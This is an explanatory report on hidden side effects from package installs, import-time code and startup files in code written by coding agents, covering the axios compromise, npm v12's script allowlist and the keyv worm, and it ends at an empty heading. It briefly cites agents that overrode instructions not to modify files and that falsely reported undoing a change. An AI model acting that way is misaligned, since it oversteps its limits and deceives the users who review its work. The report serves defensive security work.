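# Hidden side effects from libraries, package installs and telemetry in agent-written code

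## What a hidden side effect is

A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs commands and reacts to the results with little or no human input between steps. A program around the model, the harness, executes those commands and decides which of them need a person's approval. Agents, like human programmers, download ready-made libraries, so much of the code in the finished project comes from elsewhere. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) lists this freedom to install software as both a benefit and a risk. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole software projects, the agent has administrator rights and network access inside a container (an isolated environment on a host machine), and the instructions describe it as "allowed and expected to install missing dependencies".

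Library code runs with the agent's permissions, and some of what it does has effects outside the program. In computer science, a "side effect" is anything a function does besides returning a value, including changing a variable in memory. An *external side effect* is one that changes something or sends a message outside the running program, such as creating a file on disk, making a network request or altering a row in a database. A *hidden side effect* is an external side effect that does not appear in the agent's own code because other code or configuration causes it. The agent's own code means everything the agent wrote for the task, including shell commands.

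A side effect is hidden when the agent's code does not state it. If an agent writes a line that tells a library to save a chart as `sales.png`, the library writes the file, but the effect is not hidden because the line names the file. If the same call also creates a cache folder in the user's home directory, that is a hidden side effect. A rough test is whether a competent programmer who had never used the library could predict the effect from the agent's code alone.

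Most hidden side effects, like that cache folder, are harmless and intended by the library's author. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues, 2023) examines how attackers abuse the installation and use of libraries, but the features it describes have ordinary purposes, such as compiling code for the user's machine. Some Python packages need to set themselves up whenever Python starts, and the Python Enhancement Proposals, the documents in which Python's developers settle changes to the language, now include a format for declaring this. Telemetry, data about its own use that software sends to its maker, is more contested but also intentional. Malicious packages use the same features, so the mechanism alone is not enough to determine whether an effect is benign.

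### Bugs, open commands and vulnerabilities

A bug in the agent's code is a mistake in lines the agent wrote. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by coding assistants, describes an agent that presented its code as ready for production although it contained 16 serious SQL injection flaws, which let outsiders insert their own commands into a database query. A reviewer can find those flaws from the agent's code alone.

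The same goes for harm that an agent does openly. In another case from that study, an agent changed core configuration files despite explicit instructions not to modify any existing code. That is a serious failure, but the changes are visible, and a harness that asks for approval can stop such a command before it runs.

Vulnerabilities are easy to confuse with hidden side effects, since both can come from a library when the agent's own code is fine. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten language models solve 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and examined the library versions they specified. Those versions exposed the programs to known vulnerabilities and compatibility failures. In further experiments, the researchers traced the failures to the choice of version, not the quality of the code. But a vulnerability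 is a weakness that may have no effect for years, until somebody exploits it, while a hidden side effect happens in ordinary use, when the library is working as its author built it.

*How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) mentions the event-stream compromise and Log4Shell together as examples of vulnerabilities that spread through dependencies, but this report distinguishes them. Log4Shell was a flaw in a Java logging library that did damage only where an attacker exploited it. In the event-stream case, attackers put malicious code in a package that event-stream depended on, so normal use of event-stream installed and ran the code. Upgrading to a repaired version fixes a flaw like Log4Shell, but it doesn't help with a library that sends data by design.

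### Packages, registries and lockfiles

A package is a bundle of code with a name, a version number and a list of the other packages it needs. Programmers publish packages on a registry, a server from which anyone can download them: PyPI for Python, npm's registry for JavaScript. The tool that does the downloading is a package manager, such as pip or npm. Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*, describe its work in a fixed order. It reads the project's list of wanted packages, asks the registry which versions exist, picks versions that are compatible with one another, and downloads them. (Go is an exception on one point: it has no central registry and fetches code from sites such as GitHub.)

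The list of wanted packages is called the manifest. For each package, a developer can name one exact version (called pinning), allow a range of versions, or give no version, which usually means the latest compatible one. The package manager then generates a second file, the lockfile, which records the exact version it selected for every package. In an example from Gamage and colleagues, an excerpt from the manifest of a project called Modelina lists a parser at version `^11.1.0`, where the caret means "this version or any later one below 12". The lockfile records the selected version, 11.1.1, along with a checksum of the download and the name of another package that the parser needs but the manifest excerpt doesn't list.

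That further package is a transitive dependency, meaning that it is installed because another package needs it. Arafat counted direct and transitive dependencies in 500 popular projects, 50 from each of ten registries. The npm projects listed 30.9 packages on average and pulled in another 52.8. For PyPI the figures were 4.2 and 6.1, and for Maven, which serves Java, 5.4 and 74.9. Individual projects varied widely around these averages. *PyPitfall* (2025) covers 378,573 PyPI packages and reports a much higher average of 129.6 transitive dependencies per package, partly because it counts a package again each time it appears in the dependency tree. Its 48 million entries include only 57,767 different packages. On either count, a manifest usually lists fewer than half of the packages that are installed.

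Without a lockfile, the same text can also install different code on different days. *Scanning the Harness* (2026), a survey of configuration files for coding agents, found package declarations without a fixed version in 260 setups, or 9.8% of the total. These were typically commands that download an add-on tool for the agent and immediately run it. Adding a version number fixes the version of that package, but the versions of its dependencies can still change unless a lockfile or similar record covers them.

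### One package and five lines

Take a hypothetical task. A user asks a coding agent for a chart of monthly sales. The agent picks a Python package, here the invented `salesplot`, adds its name to the manifest, runs `pip install salesplot`, and saves this script as `report.py`:

```
import salesplot
data = salesplot.read("sales.csv")
chart = salesplot.Chart(data)
chart.by_month()
chart.save("sales.png")
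```

Then it runs `python report.py`, and the chart appears. Other people's code had four occasions to run.

| Moment | What sets it off | What the agent's text shows | Techniques in Ladisa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | `pip install salesplot` | One package name, no version, no transitive dependencies | Install hooks, build scripts, build extensions |
| Interpreter start | `python report.py` | The name of the agent's own script | None |
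| Import | Line 1 | The package name | Code that runs on import |
| Function call | Lines 2 to 5 | Function names and arguments | Code in common methods and in constructors |

The ordering comes from Ladisa and colleagues, who reviewed malicious packages, reports of past attacks and the manuals of seven package managers. They identified three install-time and four runtime techniques that a dependency can use to get its code to run, and they say the list may be incomplete. The table includes six of the seven. It omits the plugin that runs during a Java build, because that has no counterpart in a five-line Python script. The table also includes interpreter start, which is not on their list.

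An install command alone doesn't show whether *installation* will run any package code. If a Python package comes as source code, pip may have to run its build script, but installing a ready-built package runs none of its code. Pip prefers the ready-built form where one exists. An agent that types `pip install salesplot` hasn't specified which form to use for that package or any of its transitive dependencies. In other languages, npm lets packages supply install scripts, while Go runs no package code during installation. The effect can also recur on other machines. *ICAE-Bench* grades each project in a fresh container that keeps nothing the agent installed by hand, so the agent has to write its installation steps into the project, and anyone who sets up the project later repeats them.

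*Interpreter start* is the hardest moment to detect from the agent's text. Before running any script, the interpreter, which is the program that executes Python code, checks certain folders for startup files that packages may have left. According to the Python documentation's *site* page, executable entries in these files run every time Python starts, even if nobody uses the package. If `salesplot` has such a file, the file's code runs before line 1 of `report.py`, and again next week when the user starts an unrelated Python script in the same installation.

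The Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15* explains that when a program imports a module, Python finds the file, reads it, compiles it and executes all its top-level code, meaning everything that is not inside a function. If `salesplot` imports other packages, their top-level code runs as well. Ladisa and colleagues point out that in Python, JavaScript and Ruby this happens even if the program never uses the module. Python 3.15, released in October 2026, lets a programmer mark an import as lazy, which postpones these steps until the program first needs the module.

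The agent's text is most informative at a *function call*. Lines 2 to 5 name a file to read and a file to write, and a reviewer can check both. `Chart(data)` is a constructor, a function that creates an object. Ladisa and colleagues single out constructors because nearly every user of a library has to call one. The call could also fetch a font from the internet or report to the vendor that somebody has made a chart, and a reviewer couldn't rule this out from the line alone.

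### Ambient authority

The script only has to read one file and write another. The code inside `salesplot` can do much more because of what security researchers call ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines this as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens or stays shut depending on who walks up to it. Unix file permissions work this way. A program that asks to open a file presents no credential for that file, and the request succeeds or fails based on the account the program runs under.

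In the sales task, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts pip, and pip may start a build script. Each of these processes has environment variables, named settings in which developers often keep passwords and access keys. By default, a new process inherits the variables of the process that started it, according to the Python documentation's *subprocess* page. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) reports that a coding agent's child processes receive keys for Amazon's cloud or OpenAI's models because the harness did not remove them. Child processes also inherit access to files and the network. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) observes that an unrestricted shell command can reach the network, read secrets and rewrite a project's version history with the user's privileges. Code that runs on import or in a function call has the same access as the script, because it executes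 inside the script's own process.

Both of those papers mainly address an attacker who misleads the agent with planted text. A library can cause hidden side effects even when nobody has misled the agent. Once the agent has installed and imported it for a good reason, the operating system has no ordinary way to tell a file access by `salesplot` from one by `report.py`, because both belong to the same user. Miller and colleagues contrast this with capability systems, in which a program can use only what somebody has given it. In such a system, the script could give `salesplot` access to `sales.csv` and nothing else.

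What the package can access depends on where the agent runs. In a fresh container that holds only the project, there may be little to find. On a personal laptop, as Vyskočil and colleagues stress, the agent and the code it installs have the same access as the user, including to login credentials.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the `salesplot` manual has a page explaining that every new chart sends an anonymous usage count to the vendor, but neither the agent nor the user has opened it. The effect is still hidden, because the definition concerns what a reader can learn from the agent's code, and the five lines are the same with or without the manual page. The disclosure surely matters for questions of blame or consent. But it isn't realistic to expect people to read the documentation for every package, since the average npm project in Arafat's sample has about 84, counting both direct and transitive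 ones.

The Python Steering Council's *PEP 829* decision makes a similar distinction. It approved a new kind of startup file that names the function a package will run, whereas the old kind could hold arbitrary code. The council welcomed the benefit to people who inspect the files, but asked the proposal's author to acknowledge that the change doesn't reduce the threat of malicious packages running code at startup. A declaration in a package's files helps people who look there, but the usage count in `salesplot` stays hidden unless the agent's code mentions it, for instance through a setting that turns it on or off.

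Suppose instead that the agent opened the manual page, wrote the same five lines and left the usage count out of its report to the user. The effect is still hidden, for the same reason as before. The agent's knowledge matters for judging the agent, which has now also failed to report something relevant. Hidden side effects and reporting failures can each occur without the other. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* describes an agent that repeatedly claimed to have undone an unauthorized configuration change when it had not. The report was false, but the change was not a hidden side effect, because the agent made it directly and anyone could find it in the files.

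Leaving knowledge out of the definition is also practical. The manual of any popular library is probably in a model's training data, and it is far from clear when that should count as knowing about the effect. It is much easier to check whether a piece of text mentions a network request. However, this gives a slightly awkward result when an agent mentions the usage count only in its closing message, because the user then knows about it but a colleague who opens `report.py` a month later does not.

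## Code that runs when a package is installed

A dependency's code can first run during installation, and until July 2026 npm ran it without requiring the user's approval. Suppose a coding agent building a JavaScript program adds axios, a popular library for making HTTP requests, to the manifest as `"axios": "^1.14.0"` and runs `npm install`. npm first chooses a version of axios and of every transitive dependency. It then downloads each package as a compressed archive and unpacks it into a folder called `node_modules`, without yet running any of the package's code.

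Each npm package has its own `package.json` file, which can contain commands named `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`. Before version 12, npm ran these in that order for every package in the dependency tree that had them, including packages that neither the agent nor the user knew about. According to npm's *scripts* page, npm passes each command to the system's shell, and the command can start any executable file, not just JavaScript. A package can also trigger a build without listing any script. If it contains a file called `binding.gyp` and has no `preinstall` or `install` command, npm compiles its native code with a tool called node-gyp.

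Install-time code runs with the user's full privileges and before any program has called the package, as *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) points out. The agent itself writes only a two-word command and a line in the manifest.

### Python, Rust and Go

Other package managers differ in when they first run a dependency's code, and in what a user can do about it.

| Tool and format | When a dependency's code can first run | How a user can refuse |
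|---|---|---|
| npm before v12 | During installation | `--ignore-scripts`, for all packages at once |
| pip, source archive | During installation, when pip builds the package | `--only-binary :all:`, which rejects source archives |
| pip, wheel | After installation | No install script to refuse |
| Cargo (Rust) | When the project is next compiled | No setting for a dependency's build script |
| Go | When the program or its tests run | No install script to refuse |

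As the `salesplot` example showed, pip runs a package's build code only if the package comes as source code, not in the ready-built format called a wheel. Before pip 25.0, however, a malicious wheel could overwrite parts of pip itself and so run code at the end of the installation. Pip has no list of packages that may run build code, but a user who rejects source archives in general can make exceptions by name. If an agent installs the same package on two machines, the build code may run on only one of them because a matching wheel is available for the other.

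Cargo, Rust's package manager, downloads packages without running them. But a Rust package can include a build script, a program that Cargo compiles and runs on the user's machine before it compiles the package. Some packages also contain procedural macros, which generate code and run inside the compiler. An agent nearly always compiles the project soon after adding a dependency, so the delay between downloading the code and running it gives little protection. Proposals to sandbox build scripts and to add an allowlist have been open since 2018 and 2024 respectively, but neither had led to a change by the first half of 2026.

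Go runs no package code during installation or compilation. To maintain this, its developers have repeatedly tightened the list of options that a package containing C code can pass to the C compiler.

### What install scripts are for

npm's own advice to package authors is strict: the only valid use of `preinstall` and `install` is compilation that has to happen on the user's machine. Native code is the standard example. Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* names bcrypt, sqlite3 and grpc as packages that compile C++ code during installation, because their authors can't supply a finished binary for every combination of operating system and processor.

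Packages use install scripts more freely than the advice recommends. The starter projects for ApostropheCMS, a content management system, include seven packages that need them, according to its *npm v12 and install scripts (allowScripts)*. Among the seven are an image-processing library, a database driver, a build tool that downloads a binary for the user's platform, and a shim that adapts the admin interface to different versions of a framework. Puppeteer, a library for controlling a web browser, has long used its install script to download a copy of Chrome. A Mintlify-hosted copy of the documentation for Bun, another JavaScript package manager, lists database setup as a common use of install scripts, with a `postinstall` command that changes the database's structure.

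*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) found install scripts in 2.2% of npm packages, and *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* still cited that figure in March 2026. Even this small share can affect most projects. The average npm project in Arafat's sample has about 84 packages, so at 2.2%, roughly two would have install scripts. This is only a rough estimate, because the packages people use are not a random sample of the registry and the 2.2% figure is five years old.

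The 2021 study also searched the scripts for suspicious content, such as download commands and references to the system's password files. Of the 74 packages that matched, 11 were malicious, and all 11 sent user data to an outside address. The other 63 were benign, so a download command in an install script is fairly weak evidence that a package is malicious.

### The axios compromise

On 31 March 2026, an attacker used npm's install scripts to run malicious code through axios, a library with more than 100 million downloads a week. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) counts 174,000 npm packages that depend on axios.

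The attack began about two weeks earlier, according to the library's lead maintainer, whose account Solar Designer (2026) quoted on the oss-security mailing list. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, with channels and profiles of supposed team members, and then to a video meeting. During the meeting, a message said that something on the maintainer's system was out of date. The maintainer installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan (a program that lets an outsider control the machine). The trojan gave the attackers the maintainer's npm login details.

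The timeline in the maintainer's account, in UTC, is short:

- 30 March, 05:57: the attackers publish a new package called `plain-crypto-js`.
- 31 March, 00:21: they publish axios 1.14.1, which lists `plain-crypto-js` as a dependency.
- Around 01:00: they publish axios 0.30.4 with the same addition, for projects on the older release line. Outsiders notice and file reports, which the attackers delete from the compromised account.
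- 01:38: another axios contributor proposes marking the releases as deprecated, draws attention to the deleted reports and contacts npm.
- 03:15: npm removes both axios versions, and 14 minutes later `plain-crypto-js`.

The malicious versions were available for just under three hours. During that time, an install would have fetched 1.14.1 for any project that specified `^1.14.0` and had no lockfile pinning an earlier version, because the caret accepts later releases.

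Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* compared axios 1.14.1 with the previous release and found that all 85 source files were identical. The only difference was one added line in `package.json`, which named `plain-crypto-js` as a dependency. Endor Labs searched the package and found that axios never imports `plain-crypto-js`, so the dependency's only function was to be installed. The hidden side effect was far removed from the agent's code, which would have been the same on 30 and 31 March, as would the library code it called.

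Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) report in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* that a `postinstall` script in `plain-crypto-js` identified the operating system and fetched a matching backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux. The backdoor contacted the attackers' server every 60 seconds for instructions, and could list files and run further commands. The researchers, who work for Google, attribute the attack to a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. They also mention another group's recent campaign, which compromised Python packages including LiteLLM.

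The script also tried to remove its traces by deleting itself and replacing the package's `package.json` with a clean copy. The United Nations University warned that anyone who opened the folder afterwards would find no install script. An agent checking the project a day later could have read every file in `node_modules` and found nothing wrong. Better evidence was in places the script did not clean, such as the lockfile, which would still list `plain-crypto-js`, and the build and network logs.

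### OpenAI's signing workflow

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that a workflow the company used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and executed the malicious axios 1.14.1 on 31 March. The workflow ran on GitHub Actions, a service that executes jobs automatically when developers change or release code. The workflow had access to a signing certificate, which lets macOS confirm that an application comes from OpenAI, and to the material for notarization, Apple's additional check on software distributed outside its store. The certificate covered ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

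OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not obtained the certificate. It cited when the code ran, how the job received the certificate, the order of the job's steps, and other factors it did not specify. It still treated the certificate as compromised. The company hired an outside forensics firm, replaced the certificate, published new builds, and worked with Apple to stop anyone from notarizing new software with the old one. It gave Mac users until 8 May to update before revoking the old certificate.

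The company said that passwords and OpenAI API keys were not affected, and that the problem concerned only its Mac applications. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It also checked past notarizations made with the old material and confirmed that all of them were expected. A lack of evidence doesn't prove that nothing happened, especially when the script deletes itself. But the notarization check is stronger than a search for traces on the affected machine, because misuse of the certificate for notarization would have left a record with Apple that the attackers had no obvious way to erase.

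OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfigured GitHub workflow. The workflow referred to an action (a reusable step) by a floating tag, which can point to different code over time, instead of by the identifier of one exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages, so it accepted a release that was only hours old.

Both faults explain why the job picked up the malicious version. A package for making HTTP requests could run code in a job that handled a signing certificate because of the ambient authority described earlier. OpenAI's reference to timing suggests that the script ran before the certificate reached the job, or at least not while it was exposed. If the company had installed packages in a separate job with no access to signing material, it would have had less need to reason about timing. There is no indication in the account that a coding agent wrote or ran the workflow,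 and the incident could have happened without one.

### What npm v12 changed

*npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) dates the release of npm 12 to 8 July 2026. According to stephane-robert.info, this was the first time in sixteen years that npm stopped running dependencies' install scripts automatically. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) lists the behaviors that used to be automatic and now need permission.

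The largest change is that npm no longer runs `preinstall`, `install` or `postinstall` scripts from dependencies. It also blocks implicit node-gyp builds, because an attacker could otherwise leave out the script and supply a `binding.gyp` file. npm still runs the project's own scripts, since anyone who installs a project is assumed to have already chosen to trust it.

npm also stopped fetching dependencies straight from Git repositories, whether the project asks for them or another package does. GitHub had found that these could run code even when a user had turned scripts off. As GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains, a configuration file inside the repository could change which program npm started when it meant to start Git. So for years, a cautious developer who typed `--ignore-scripts` had less protection than the name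 of the option implied. Dependencies from other web addresses, typically an archive on a vendor's site, now need permission as well. Local files and folders do not.

GitHub said it targeted install scripts because attackers prefer them, since they can steal credentials immediately, without waiting for someone to run a program that uses the package. The company acknowledged that several popular packages need their scripts, so it kept a way to turn them back on.

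### How the allowlist works

Permission is recorded in a field called `allowScripts` in the project's `package.json`. A short example, with entries of the kinds that ApostropheCMS describes, looks like this:

```
"allowScripts": {
  "sharp@0.34.5": true,
  "better-sqlite3": true,
  "vue-demi": false
}
```

The first entry lets only version 0.34.5 of the image library sharp run its install scripts. The second covers every version of the database driver, including future ones. The third blocks a package permanently. Developers usually add these entries by running `npm approve-scripts` with a package's name, which approves the installed version unless they ask to cover all versions. Another option approves every package waiting for review at once. Denials take precedence, so approving everything doesn't unblock a package that somebody has blocked.

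npm skips install scripts that don't have permission to run, finishes the installation and prints a list of what it skipped. ApostropheCMS warns in its guide that an installation may therefore look successful although a binary is missing, so the failure appears only later, when somebody uploads an image or deploys the site. After approving the package, the developer also has to run `npm rebuild` to carry out the skipped build. For releases, the guide recommends a strict mode in which an unreviewed script stops the installation.

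npm was late to this arrangement. pnpm, another package manager for the same registry, stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default in January 2025, with a list of exceptions that each project kept for itself. It later added an interactive command for choosing them, and since version 11 an unreviewed script makes the installation fail unless the project changes that setting. Bun also blocked scripts by default before npm did, but it comes with a built-in list of well-known packages that it trusts when they come from the npm registry. The copy of its documentation on Mintlify names esbuild, puppeteer and sharp among them. Bun's choice avoids many broken installations, at the price that a user may never learn which packages have permission. Once a project writes its own list, the built-in one no longer applies.

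npm's developers introduced the new rules in stages. In the first stage, npm only printed a notice about unreviewed scripts and ran them anyway. GitHub advised projects to upgrade to version 11.16, review the warnings and save their approvals before v12 arrived. ApostropheCMS notes that Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, comes with an 11.x version of npm in its current releases up to version 26. Someone who installs Node.js and changes nothing may therefore still have an npm that warns about install scripts and then runs them.

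### What approval covers

The axios attack is close to an ideal case for the allowlist. `plain-crypto-js` was less than a day old when axios added it as a dependency, so no project could have approved it by name. By default, npm v12 would have downloaded the package but skipped its install script. Since axios never imported the package, the malicious code would have stayed on disk without running.

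A package that a project has already approved is a harder case. ApostropheCMS's guide recommends approving established build tools by name, for any version, because an approval for one version stops working at the next routine update and the project may end up without a binary it needs. The guide notes that such an entry trusts all future versions. If someone took over the account of sharp's maintainer, as happened with axios, every project with `"sharp": true` would run whatever the new release contained. A proposed change on WordPress's tracker would instead deny every dependency's install script and make the installation fail if an unreviewed one appeared.

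Approving install scripts one version at a time closes most of that gap. However, a script that downloads a file without checking its contents can receive a different file later, even though the script itself hasn't changed. Frequent updates also require frequent approvals, and a developer who has approved many versions of a package such as sharp without incident is unlikely to study the next one closely.

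`allowScripts` also controls only whether a script runs, not its access to files, credentials and the network. Some package managers restrict that access instead. opam, the OCaml package manager, runs build and installation commands without network access and limits where they can write. Nix, a package manager for whole systems, builds packages under a separate user account with its own view of the file system, and allows network access only for downloads whose checksums are specified in advance. Compilation scripts can usually work under such limits, but a script that downloads a browser needs an exception.

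Coding agents add a difficulty because the allowlist is part of `package.json`, a file they edit all the time. An agent that finds a missing binary can repair the project by approving the package, and no person has to agree unless the harness treats the approval command as sensitive. A reviewer can at least see in the manifest diff that `better-sqlite3` may now run code during installation, though not what that code does. Previously, it was impossible to tell from an npm manifest which packages could do this.

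Finally, a malicious package can run its code without an install script. On 14 July 2026, six days after the release of v12, an attacker published five malicious versions of packages for AsyncAPI, a format for describing message-based software. Microsoft (2026) found that none declared an install script. The code ran when a program imported the package, so turning scripts off made no difference. Microsoft thinks the attacker deliberately avoided install scripts to get past security tools that look for them. The attacker may also have been responding to v12, but six days is too short a gap to show that, and the technique was not new.

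Here, the allowlist means that malicious code can first run when the package is imported rather than when it is installed. That still helps on a build server that only downloads packages and checks their licenses, because the server never imports them. But an agent that installs a library usually runs a program that uses it a minute later.

### Editor and agent configuration files

Attackers have also used a project's own files, not just packages. Code editors and coding agents read configuration files from the folder they open, and some of those files can contain commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are coding agents that can run a command whenever a session starts in a project. Developers use this for harmless tasks such as setting up a test environment. If an attacker adds such a command to a repository, it can run on the machine of anyone who downloads and opens the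 repository, even if they never run `npm install`.

The largest case so far began on 4 August 2026 with keyv, a widely used library for storing temporary data. According to Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm package hijacked in supply chain attack* (2026), the attacker placed editor configuration files in keyv's repository and shortly afterwards published a malicious version of the package. The malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It searched each machine for login credentials and used any that could publish npm packages to release infected versions of those packages as routine updates. It reached more than 400 packages. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) counted over 1,300 malicious versions of packages that together had two billion downloads a month.

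The worm had two ways of starting. In the packages, it used a `preinstall` script, which npm v12 would have skipped unless the project had approved that package. For this reason, Microsoft's recommendations included updating to v12. If the worm found GitHub credentials, it could also add configuration files for Claude and the editor Visual Studio Code to the repositories it could reach. According to record *MAL-2026-11524* in OSV, a public vulnerability database, these files start the malware when a developer or an AI coding agent opens a copy of the repository. npm's allowlist doesn't prevent this, because the editor or the agent's harness starts the command without npm.

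Under the definition used here, this is a hidden side effect that comes from configuration alone. It can happen before the agent has written any code or read the user's request. The files are short and easy to find for someone who knows where to look, but they sit in folders whose names begin with a dot, which many tools don't list.

So far, configuration files look like an additional route for attackers, giving them a second chance where an install script fails. The dates only partly fit the explanation that attackers turned to these files because npm v12 had disabled install scripts by default. SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* describes a campaign from June 2026, before v12's release, that used seven kinds of configuration file, including those of Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The August worm still relied on an install script to spread through npm, four weeks after the release.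 Its success suggests that many machines were still running older versions of npm or had scripts enabled.

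## Code that runs at program start and on import

The AsyncAPI attack showed that blocking install scripts does not stop code that runs when a program loads a library. That code runs every time someone starts a program that imports the library, whereas an install script runs only once per installation.

### What an import line sets off

Importing a module executes its top-level code and that of any modules it imports, as in the `salesplot` example. If the module belongs to a package, Python first executes the package's initializer, `__init__.py`. *The Import Tax* (Pittala, 2026) measured the imports of the 500 most-downloaded PyPI packages and found that the median import loaded 105 modules, many from Python's standard library. Python keeps a table of the modules it has loaded, so importing the same module again in the same process does not rerun its code.

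*Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026) points out that importing a module doesn't run the bodies of its functions, but definitions can run other code. Python runs the body of a class as soon as it reaches the class. It also applies decorators, which are functions that modify the function or class written below them, and evaluates the default values of arguments. In the package scitex-genai, one default value was an API key read from the environment, so importing the module read the key even if the program never created the object that needed it. The developers later moved this step inside the function because the module ignored changes made to the key after the import.

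Suppose the initializer of `salesplot`, the invented chart package, contains an update check:

```
from http.client import HTTPSConnection

def latest_version():
    server = HTTPSConnection("salesplot.example")
    server.request("GET", "/latest")
    return server.getresponse().read().decode()

LATEST = latest_version()
```

The last line of the `salesplot` module calls the function, so the first line of the agent's script, `import salesplot`, sends a request to the vendor's server before the script has read any sales data. Deleting the rest of the script wouldn't stop the request. The request contains nothing about the sales, but the vendor learns the machine's internet address and roughly when someone ran the script. If the server is down, the import fails, and the agent gets a network error from a line with no visible network code.

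Smaller effects are routine. When a module is first imported, Python normally saves a compiled copy to disk to speed up later imports. Pittala found that macOS also runs a security check on each new compiled library that a package loads. Some packages print text when a program imports them. Pittala discovered this when an early version of the measuring program, written to read only a timing, crashed on packages including openai, pillow and nltk.

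### Selection and activation

Chen and Li distinguish selection, which determines the file Python loads under a given name, from activation, which is what that file then does. Activation ends when nothing more will happen until the program calls one of the package's functions. In the example, the update check is part of activation, but drawing the chart is not.

Attackers can use misleading package names to get the wrong code selected, but this can also happen by accident. Python normally searches the script's own folder before the installed packages. If the agent had named its script `salesplot.py` instead of `report.py`, the import line would have loaded the script itself rather than the installed package.

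The usual protections mostly control which version of a package gets installed. A lockfile with checksums ensures that two machines install the same version of `salesplot`, but importing it still runs the update check in its initializer on both.

### The ImportMine study

ImportMine (Chen and Li, September 2026) examines import bugs in legitimate Python packages. Chen and Li searched three years of changes in 110,165 active code repositories linked to PyPI and used automatic filters to narrow these to 16,673 candidates. They reviewed the candidates by hand and confirmed 1,429 bugs in 1,302 repositories. They also searched public security advisories, set aside 383 records about malicious packages, and found 31 import-related vulnerabilities in the other 235. Twenty of these took effect during initialization, before the program had called any of the package's functions.

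Two thirds of the 1,429 bugs were circular imports, in which two modules each need the other before either has finished loading. Of the 1,347 bugs that took effect during initialization, 1,314 stopped or disrupted the program. Only 33 had what the researchers call authority effects, meaning the code used or changed something the process had permission to access, such as files, the network, credentials or security settings.

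Plugins account for a large share of those 33. Some programs search the installed packages for plugins when they start and load whatever they find, so a package can run in a program that doesn't import it by name. Only 15 of the 1,347 bugs arose while a program was loading plugins this way, but 13 of those 15 had authority effects.

The advisories describe fewer but more serious problems. Of the 20 vulnerabilities, 18 were rated High or Critical, 14 let an attacker run arbitrary code, and five let an attacker get past a login or similar check. The sample is small, and several advisories describe the same flaw, so the 20 vulnerabilities have only 14 distinct causes, in ten packages. Advisories also exist mainly for flaws considered serious, so the 90% rated High or Critical can't be generalized to all import bugs.

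Eight of the 20 involved Python code that another program had generated. For example, datamodel-code-generator turns a description of a data format into Python classes. Before its developers fixed the flaw, someone could write a description that inserted an extra statement into one of those classes. The statement ran only when a program later imported the generated file. A coding agent that uses such a tool writes one command and one import line, and neither contains the harmful statement.

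To test whether existing tools could detect import bugs, the researchers built a benchmark of 228 pairs of small programs, each with a faulty version and a repaired one. They ran Pylint on pairs with circular imports and Pyright on pairs with missing imports. Both are popular tools that check code without running it. The researchers also ran both tools on the original projects behind those pairs.

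| Tool and code | Faulty versions with the right warning | Warning disappeared after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pylint, small programs | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Pyright, small programs | 48 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Pylint, original projects | 14 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Pyright, original projects | 12 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Pylint and Pyright caught every fault in the small programs but usually gave the same warning after the repair. Many repairs keep the import and only delay it, or add a check in case the package is missing. Both tools analyze which modules import which, but whether the program fails depends on what has already run when the import happens. The test is a slightly unfair measure of both tools, which aren't designed to predict import-time behavior. It also covers only imports that fail, so it doesn't show whether any tool could find an import that succeeds and sends a request.

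ImportMine covers legitimate packages with bugs that somebody fixed or reported, so its 33 authority effects are a share of known bugs and don't measure how often imports have external side effects. The update check in `salesplot` wouldn't count, because it works as its author intended. Counting the ordinary packages that contact a server or write files on import would need a different method, such as importing each one in isolation and recording its system calls (its requests to the operating system).

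### Files that run whenever Python starts

Older startup files, whose names end in `.pth`, let a package run code without the program importing it. These files are meant to list additional folders where Python should search for modules, one per line. But Python executes any line that begins with the word `import`, including further statements after a semicolon. The proposal to replace this feature, which the Python Steering Council later accepted, describes code execution as a side effect of how Python implements the files.

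Some ordinary software depends on `.pth` files to run code when Python starts. In the discussion before the Python Steering Council's decision, one participant listed seven `.pth` files on a computer running Fedora Linux. One belonged to Fedora's crash reporter and another to setuptools, a packaging tool. The other five came from packages such as protobuf and set up names that several packages share.

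A ready-built Python package can include a `.pth` file, so telling pip to reject source archives doesn't protect against these files. Starting Python with `-S` disables them, but Python then normally can't find the installed packages.

### The LiteLLM incident

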